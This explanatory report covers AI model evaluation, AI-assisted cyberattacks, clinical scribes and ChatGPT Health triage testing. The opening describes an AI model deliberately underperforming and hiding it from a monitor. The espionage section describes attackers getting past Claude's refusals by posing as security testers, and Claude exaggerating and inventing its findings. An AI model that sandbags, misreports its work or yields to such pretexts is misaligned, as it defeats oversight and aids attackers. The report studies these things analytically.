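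Threshold decisions also rely on the assumption that a model does its best when tested. When OpenAI instructed Astra to answer badly on purpose and conceal it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors on one set of questions, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if Astra attempted it secretly. This matters for ratings that rest on low scores, such as the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology. It does not weaken the Critical cyber rating, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

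Governments can overrule the companies on access. In June 2026, a US export order briefly restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption and later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A security team that relies on a restricted model can therefore lose it without breaking any rule, so it needs a second tool it can switch to the same day.

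## Attacks carried out with language models

Records of real attacks show how people have used language models to break into networks so far, though they often don't show which model the attackers used or how much it helped. Anthropic disclosed the first large case in November 2025. A year later, officials in several countries were reporting a surge in attacks or data breaches, but there was much less evidence of what AI had contributed than in the first case.

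### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the group tried to get into about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in only a handful of cases. The attackers got round Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security firm testing a client's defences, which verified access should make harder.

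Anthropic said that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a piece of work. If a model sends 900 requests to a network and a person makes five decisions, the model has carried out nearly all the actions, but the attack might fail without those five decisions. Ordinary scanning software would also score high on this measure.

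Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is probably less of an obstacle now, since newer models have completed whole attacks on the AI Security Institute's ranges without supervision.

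Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told the news site Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations look for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders could not check who the attackers were or how much Claude had done. Anthropic also benefits if people believe its model is powerful and its monitoring works. But Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions and Claude's replies, so there is little reason to doubt that Claude took part. The 80 to 90% figure and the group's identity are less certain.

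### What officials counted in autumn 2026

For much of 2026, British officials were expecting a rise in attacks that had not yet arrived. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the case on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), in which three of its staff described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

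The two statements can both be true. Victims may need weeks to discover and report a break-in. Some attackers may also have switched to AI tools, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks as a whole. The NCSC gave no number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise is new activity.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attacks reported by organisations in several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The evidence that AI was involved is the use of "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses that let a model plan and carry out an attack. Security teams developed these frameworks to test their own defences.

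The FBI's 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), covers the same kind of tool. The FBI writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The warning dates the campaigns to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets, but it names no victims or culprits and gives no count. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

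The FBI relies on its own investigations and on reports from victims. It describes typical signs of an AI agent, such as very fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests. Conventional attack software can also be fast, so these signs are weaker evidence than a copy of the attacker's tool or instructions.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives one of the few numbers available, for an open-source framework released in July. Attackers were misusing it within weeks, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A search of internet scans up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers. The number of new panels suggests that removing the original did little to stop the tool from spreading.

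Japan has much better numbers for a different measure, the reports of unauthorised access to personal data that businesses make to its Personal Information Protection Commission. The table's daily rates for Japan are calculated from totals in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
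| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

From April to August, before the autumn wave, the commission received an average of about 192 reports a month, nearly double the previous fiscal year's rate. The October rate was about five times September's, too large a jump to be chance. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true total is probably higher.

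The number of reports can also grow faster than the number of attacks. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found a surge in breaches through outside suppliers, such as services that send companies' emails. If an intruder broke into one supplier with 100 business customers, the commission might receive 100 reports about a single attack.

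AI's part in the Japanese figures is the least certain. The totals do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentions only concern about the "possible use" of Chinese-developed AI. AI probably contributed, since the timing fits the British and American warnings, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

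*Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) summarises a Reuters survey in which 16 security firms put the increase in breaches at between 30% and 100%. Some were too busy to accept new clients. The firms blamed AI for making vulnerabilities easier to find, although not all agreed. The sample is small, and each firm sees only the victims that contact it.

On 1 December, the British centre issued a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It was responding to the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, which two OpenAI models had solved with their safeguards off, rather than to a count of attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install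 patches within hours. The November post concerned tools that criminals already had, many of them running on much weaker models. Together, the post and the warning do not show that criminals are now attacking with models as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why limits on the newest models are not enough

The NCSC found attackers using cheap open models and buying access to closed ones from illegal resellers. Neither route requires them to pass an identity check at OpenAI or Anthropic.

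Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again, and no company is there to notice the repeated attempts and close the account. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a vulnerability. CrowdStrike's description of the instructions suggests that it had seen them, so the evidence of AI involvement is stronger than in most of the autumn's reports.

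The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models also cost much less to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

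If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027, though the estimate can't support so precise a forecast. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later joint British and American test suggests that open models may take longer to catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open models, but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. Kimi K3 also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

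A lag matters less to attackers who don't need the best model. Johnson notes that a sophisticated harness, the software around the model, can turn even an easily available open model into a powerful hacking tool.

Attackers are harder to identify when they buy access from a reseller, who can pass many customers' requests through bought or stolen accounts. The AI company can still read the requests and may recognise an attack, but it sees the reseller's account and not the customer. If the company closes the account, the reseller loses some money and the customer can go to another reseller.

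Restrictions on the newest models therefore mostly give defenders time to repair their systems, by keeping the strongest tools from most attackers for some months. Repairs can be slow, however, as the backlog of unrepaired flaws found under Project Glasswing shows.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

Britain's NCSC has seen no new kinds of weakness in these incidents, and its staff wrote that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that, in their view, the frameworks do not give a typical attacker any capability that was previously out of reach. They still see "an uplift in capability", because an agent works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns at once from failed attempts and costs little to run.

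Faster and cheaper attacks can change who becomes a victim. Attackers who can try only a few targets choose those that look worth the effort. If each attempt takes little time or money, they can try many more, including people who never expected to be attacked. A small clinic with a forgotten, unpatched server may have been safe for years because nobody had bothered to look for it. The NCSC gives the similar example of an exposed access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes.

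The attacks were "preventable" in the sense that the necessary measures were well known before AI agents existed, but many organisations had not taken them.

One drawback of today's agents for attackers is that they send so many requests so quickly that an alert security team can easily detect them. Zero Energy left open whether defenders would detect an agent, since nobody was watching that network for intruders. Detection helps only if someone reacts in time, so the FBI recommends that systems automatically block stolen login details and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

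The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be designed for stealth. Some quiet attacks may already have gone undetected. The NCSC's finding that nearly everything was preventable applies only to the attacks it has seen, and investigators are more likely to see clumsy attacks than quiet ones.

### What monitoring after release can see

A company that runs its own model is in the best position to observe misuse, because it can examine users' requests and the model's answers and tool calls, as far as its privacy agreements allow. After finding the 2025 campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, and added filters to detect similar abuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. A catalogue of malicious software lists 37 group codes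 for the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, so the company now tracks many groups.

Those are the groups it caught. A company can't count the attackers whose requests looked harmless, and it can't see a model that someone has downloaded and runs themselves. If the number of banned accounts falls, fewer people may be attempting attacks, or they may have moved to an open model, and the company can't tell which from its own records. A safety case that cites low observed misuse therefore needs separate evidence that the monitoring would have caught more misuse if it had occurred.

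Victims and government agencies can examine the damage whichever model the attacker used, but they usually have to infer that a model was used at all. Investigators learn most when they recover the attacker's files, which can show the model, the harness and the instructions. Official breach counts would be more useful if the reporting form included questions about whether AI was involved and how the victim knew. Even then, the counts would not show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI.

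## AI scribes and the clinical safety case

AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, are perhaps the most widely adopted use of language models in patient records, according to *Large Language Models in Surgery*. The main danger is that somebody later acts on a wrong note, and the main protection against this is having a clinician read the draft before signing it. England requires both the supplier and the hospital or practice to explain in writing why such protections are good enough.

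### From conversation to record

A scribe's work has five steps, and mistakes can occur at each one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples from an audit of three commercial scribes. The audit ran all three on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient.

First, the clinician starts a recording. In England, the clinician does not need the patient's explicit consent when the scribe supports that patient's own care, but the organisation has to be open about it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Noise can hide words, and voices can be hard to tell apart. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use scribes, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. The products in the audit often filled such gaps with made-up content.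 When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Next, software turns the speech into text. The typical error is a misheard drug name. In one note, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The auditors compared the finished note with the consultation's transcript, not with the product's own intermediate text, so the error may instead have happened during drafting.

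A language model then drafts the note, choosing what to keep and how to phrase it. It can leave out a symptom or invent a finding. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had stated aloud. It had received a ready-made transcript, so a speech recognition error can't explain the omission.

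The clinician reviews the draft and may miss any of these errors. The approved note then goes into the patient's record. If the scribe is not connected to the record system, someone has to copy the text across and can paste it into the wrong patient's file. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* treats integration with the record system as essential, partly for this reason.

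### What the randomised trials measured

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at UCLA that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin who started using a third product, Abridge, in three waves over 24 weeks. The order was random, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The health system bought the licences, and Abridge did not fund the trial.

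| Trial and product | Clinicians | Time on notes, compared with control | Exhaustion or burnout score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 238 in three groups | 9.5% less | 0.23 points lower (scale 0–4) |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | same trial | no clear change | 0.32 points lower (scale 0–4) |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | 66 | about 20 minutes less a day | 0.44 points lower (scale 1–5) |

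*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports the Wisconsin burnout figure. The Wisconsin trial's other main measure, professional fulfilment, rose too little to meet its statistical threshold. The Nabla result on exhaustion is also compatible with no effect.

The time savings are small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, 23 seconds more than the control group, which cut its time by 18 seconds without a scribe. However, Nabla users switched the scribe on for only 29.5% of visits. If the whole gain came from those visits, it would be about 78 seconds for each note the scribe drafted, still well short of the "2 or 3 minutes" that Pharmacy Business gave as the upper end when the NHS launched its list of suppliers.

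Larger but weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, in which the 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. They had chosen to adopt scribes, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Simulations have shown much larger savings. In the simulation reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians spent 69% less time on documentation with a scribe.

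Sixteen or twenty minutes a day seems too little to explain the fall in burnout, and a senior author on the five-institution study makes the same point in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. In interviews after the trial, ten Wisconsin participants described benefits that included less mental strain and more attention for the patient. Liking the tool may also have led people to give more favourable answers on questionnaires, since everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week, but the computer logs of frequent users showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day. Burnout in that group did not change significantly. Scribes probably relieve some strain, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

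Neither trial provides a reliable error rate. UCLA's physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. At Wisconsin, an AI model scored 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness. That score is weak evidence about omissions, because AI judges often miss them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI judges pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an omission, the judges scored the flawed note lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For added or altered facts, the figure was 79% to 94%.

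### How often the drafts are wrong

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe and checked 356 of its draft notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, the physician found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. The physicians relied on their memory of the visit, so the study did not count omissions of details they had also forgotten.

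In the August 2026 audit, Fox and colleagues checked 565 notes against transcripts and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Rates for the three products ranged from 21% to 42%. The largest group of failures concerned allergies and medication. The scribes worked without patient records. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented, the rate is 24.8%.

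These percentages depend heavily on how strict the checker is. In the audit, Claude Opus 5 proposed possible errors, then Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 tried to refute each one, with another model settling disagreements. On a sample of the notes, changing only the instruction to the reviewing models raised the share of proposed errors that were upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But both also accepted every finding in their samples that the models had rejected. Either the strict count misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

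It also matters whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 sentences that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Fox and colleagues point out that the reviewers had ties to a scribe supplier. Even so, a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence is not low. If hallucinations occur independently, about 31% of 25-sentence notes would contain at least one.

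These results are hard to connect to any particular frontier model. Fox and colleagues identify the products only by letter and could not obtain version numbers, and Taylor and colleagues do not name their scribe. The Hospitalist reports an average of 3.0 potentially harmful errors per case in a 2025 test of five platforms, but does not say which models they ran on. The models that researchers do name are old. One study cited in the audit used ChatGPT-4, and one of the two scribes in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used GPT-4o. A buyer therefore can't look up the error rate of the scribe on offer and has to measure it.

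### Two safety cases for one product

England divides responsibility for that evidence between two standards. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018, and gives their legal basis as the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026. According to HTN, its questions included whether other risk management standards should replace them.

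The maker of an AI scribe and the hospital that uses it must each assess its clinical risks and produce a hazard log and a clinical safety case. The hazard log lists what could go wrong and, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, follows each hazard "from detection through risk evaluation, mitigation, and monitoring". The log is part of the evidence for the safety case. A single document could not cover both assessments well, because the maker knows how it built and tested the scribe, while the hospital knows how noisy its clinics are, which accents its patients have and how rushed its doctors are.

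NHS England's scribe guidance tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and confirm that the supplier has completed DCB0129. Staff must approve the scribe's output before anyone acts on it. The organisation should also collect monitoring data independently of the supplier. These rules also apply to pilots, which may last at most four months. Suppliers of scribes that summarise consultations also need medical device registration.

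In January 2026, NHS England published a registry of 19 suppliers that certify their own compliance. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any of the suppliers. Much therefore depends on whether a local safety officer has the time and skill to question a supplier's safety case. NHS England has promised example hazard logs and safety cases during 2026 and 2027, which should help smaller practices.

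Standards from 2018 are poorly suited to software that is updated frequently. Afshar and Baumann warn that the supplier controls the scribe and can change it without notice, so the product in week 15 may not behave like the one in week 2. They checked the usage data every two weeks for sudden shifts. A hospital could also require advance notice of updates in its contract, which would give it time to reopen the hazard log.

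### An omitted allergy

Suppose a patient tells a GP about a penicillin allergy that is not yet in the record. A simplified hazard log entry might begin like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits the allergy |
| Causes | Noise covers the word; the model leaves it out of the draft; the template has no allergy field; the note does not update the record's allergy list |
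| Harm | Another clinician prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction |
| Severity | Major, because the reaction can be fatal |
| Controls | The GP reviews the note; a separate prompt asks the GP to confirm allergies |

Likelihood is harder to judge. In an example with invented numbers, a practice holds 20,000 consultations a year, and in 200 of them a patient mentions an allergy missing from the record. The scribe omits ten of these allergies from its notes. If one omission in 50 leads to a dangerous prescription, the practice would see one such prescription every five years on average without controls.

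If the GP's review catches six of the ten omissions and the separate prompt catches half of the rest, two remain, and a dangerous prescription happens about once in 25 years. The practice might accept that risk, but the maker may supply 1,000 such practices, which together would have 40 dangerous prescriptions a year. If review catches only three of the ten omissions, the total rises to 70.

This calculation assumes that the two controls fail independently. A GP running 40 minutes late may skim the note and also click through the prompt, in which case the second control adds little.

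A practice can also easily count a control twice. The NHS template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* reports that people interpret these terms in very different ways. If a practice already counts on the GP's review when it rates the initial risk, then lists that review as a reason to lower the rating, the remaining risk will look smaller than it is.

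A control can also create a new hazard. A scribe that must always fill in the allergy field may invent an answer, like the aspirin allergy in the audit. It would be safer for the draft to mark the allergy status as unknown and for the software to prevent the GP from signing until they have dealt with it.

### Does the clinician catch the mistakes?

The estimate for the GP's review has a large effect on the result, but there is little direct evidence for it. The research review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a scribe's errors may be harder to notice, because it composes fluent text of its own instead of writing down what the clinician dictates.

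The most worrying result comes from a simulation described in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians (65% to 75%) missed each error. Scribe users might do better because they have just had the conversation that the note describes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small test of emergency discharge notes, five of six physicians removed an invented procedure, while the least experienced left it in.

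The evidence is mixed on whether omissions are especially hard to catch. In principle they should be, since the clinician has to remember what is missing and can't just delete a wrong sentence. But Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

How much clinicians edit a scribe's drafts is only a rough guide to how carefully they read them. At Davis, clinicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Many of the untouched notes may have been correct, because physicians found nothing wrong with two-thirds of the drafts they rated. The differences between individuals are more informative, as one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. In the British survey, 41% of GPs said they corrected nearly all their scribe's documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth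 of it or less. A safety case that assumes every clinician catches the same share of errors is probably wrong for many of them.

Careful review could also use up the time that a scribe saves. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Nabla users at UCLA spent an average of 3 minutes 49 seconds in total on each note. The settings differ, so this does not show that UCLA's doctors read too quickly. But the two randomised trials measured time and strain and did not test how many errors clinicians missed. A hospital that cites the time saved as a benefit should therefore check that clinicians did not save it by skimming the drafts.

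Supporters of scribes can reply that doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, so a sensibly short note could be marked down for omissions. In the discharge study, 58% of the handwritten notes omitted the same items as the AI drafts, which suggests that many of those items were unimportant.

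The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that scribes are as accurate as doctors. One supplier's own comparison found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) describes a test in which 30 raters compared notes from 11 scribes and 18 people on five standard cases. The scribes' notes scored lower, and the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) names thoroughness as a particular weakness. The most useful comparison for a safety case would be between the final notes clinicians sign when they use a scribe and those they sign when they don't.

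A practice can test its reviewers by planting omissions in training drafts and counting how many each clinician catches. It can then compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, but it has to keep some recordings long enough to check them, which adds to the privacy risk. Taylor and colleagues also suggest tracking how many notes clinicians sign without edits, since a rise could mean they have become less careful.

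Software can provide a second check, but so far a weak one. Fox and colleagues got better results when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Their most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with a planted omission and 6.2% of the sound notes. A supplier that lists such a check as a control would still have to explain what happens to the notes with omissions that the check misses, about 63% of them in this test.

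## ChatGPT Health and the test of its emergency advice

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for the public, gives advice directly to people who may be deciding whether to go to hospital, without the clinician review that an AI scribe's draft gets. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it within days of its launch in January 2026 and found that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure is correct, but the emergencies covered only two illnesses. Another team gave the same emergencies to newer models and found under-triage rates of 17% to 50%, depending on how the models had to answer.

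### A limited launch and a wide one

On 7 January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about a test result or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI wrote that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that more than 260 physicians had helped shape its answers, including how urgently to encourage people to see a clinician. At first only a small group of users had access.

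On 23 July, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to all adults in the United States on free and paid plans. By then more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Early users had held over 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. A safety test limited to the original health space would have missed most of those conversations. The models had also changed since the Mount Sinai team tested a version running on GPT-5 mini. In July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol.

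Many people use chatbots to decide whether they need care, regardless of the product's intended use. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### How the Mount Sinai team tested it

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios from 21 fields, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to choose the right level of urgency for each vignette, and they agreed closely. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Ramaswamy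 and colleagues call these edge cases and the rest clear cases.

The team ran every vignette in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative commented, and whether there was an obstacle such as lack of transport. Everything else stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute a consistent change in the advice to the detail they had altered. They also tested the actual product and published their prompts and its answers, so others could repeat the work.

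| Correct advice (clear cases) | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Press accounts disagree about the first row because the study's abstract puts "35%" and "48%" next to a phrase about dangerous failures. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports these figures as error rates, but they are the shares answered correctly. Healthcare Brew (2026) correctly reports the non-urgent result, which is that ChatGPT Health gave about 64% of these patients advice such as booking a doctor's appointment when they only needed to rest. It sent none of them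 to the emergency department.

ChatGPT Health made this kind of error much less often when it had test results. It over-triaged 95.3% of the stay-at-home responses when it had only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it also had findings. For one sore throat, it advised seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, but in none when the message included a negative strep test. Most people with a sore throat at home have no test result, so the 95.3% figure is probably closer to ordinary use, although it is based on only four scenarios.

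The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses concern an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times without full relief. In one response, ChatGPT Health correctly described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then played it down partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

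One of the journal's reviewers objected to drawing such a prominent claim from four vignettes. The authors then tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports no under-triage in 128 responses. The same reviewer concluded in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the product seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested, but also objected that 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly affected the advice.

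Across all six emergencies, ChatGPT Health failed in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. That isn't a better estimate of the risk to users, because it depends on which emergencies the researchers chose to include. ChatGPT Health recognised four emergencies every time, usually recognised a fifth, and nearly always underrated the sixth. These results support the researchers' narrower conclusion that it could miss an emergency when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. They tested only two such illnesses, so they could not say how common the problem was.

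The format could also have changed the advice. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A letter is easy to score, but it can't express advice such as "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the inhaler stops working". Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the test was easier than real use because its cases were complete and well organised, while patients leave symptoms out. But real patients can also answer follow-up questions, which could make real use easier. The study can't show which effect is larger because it allowed no second message.

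### Comments from friends and notices in a crisis

In the edge cases, a comment from a friend or relative made ChatGPT Health about four times as likely to change its advice (13.3% of responses with a comment, 3.3% without). The study's odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) makes the effect sound larger. That figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The totals alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

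The abstract describes friends and family who played symptoms down, for example by saying it was nothing serious, but some of the comments were falsely alarming. Of the 40 changes in advice, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Thirty-two of the 40 followed a comment, and 30 of those stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, comments had no significant effect on under-triage. The study therefore shows that another person's opinion can influence advice in borderline cases, but gives little evidence that it often makes the advice unsafe.

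The results on suicide-crisis notices are more worrying. When a user describes suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health should show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US crisis line, 988. The researchers tested seven such scenarios in two versions each, and ten of the 14 versions never triggered the banner. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

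Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the banner linking to the crisis line as inverted, meaning that it appeared more reliably for people who had not identified a method of suicide. According to the supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) where the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) where they did not. Those rates are almost equal, so the evidence that the banner is unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that it is inverted. ChatGPT Health sometimes responded to the danger without showing the banner. In the case of the pills, it always advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable, but it showed the banner only half the time.

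Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that over a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers all of ChatGPT, not just the health product.

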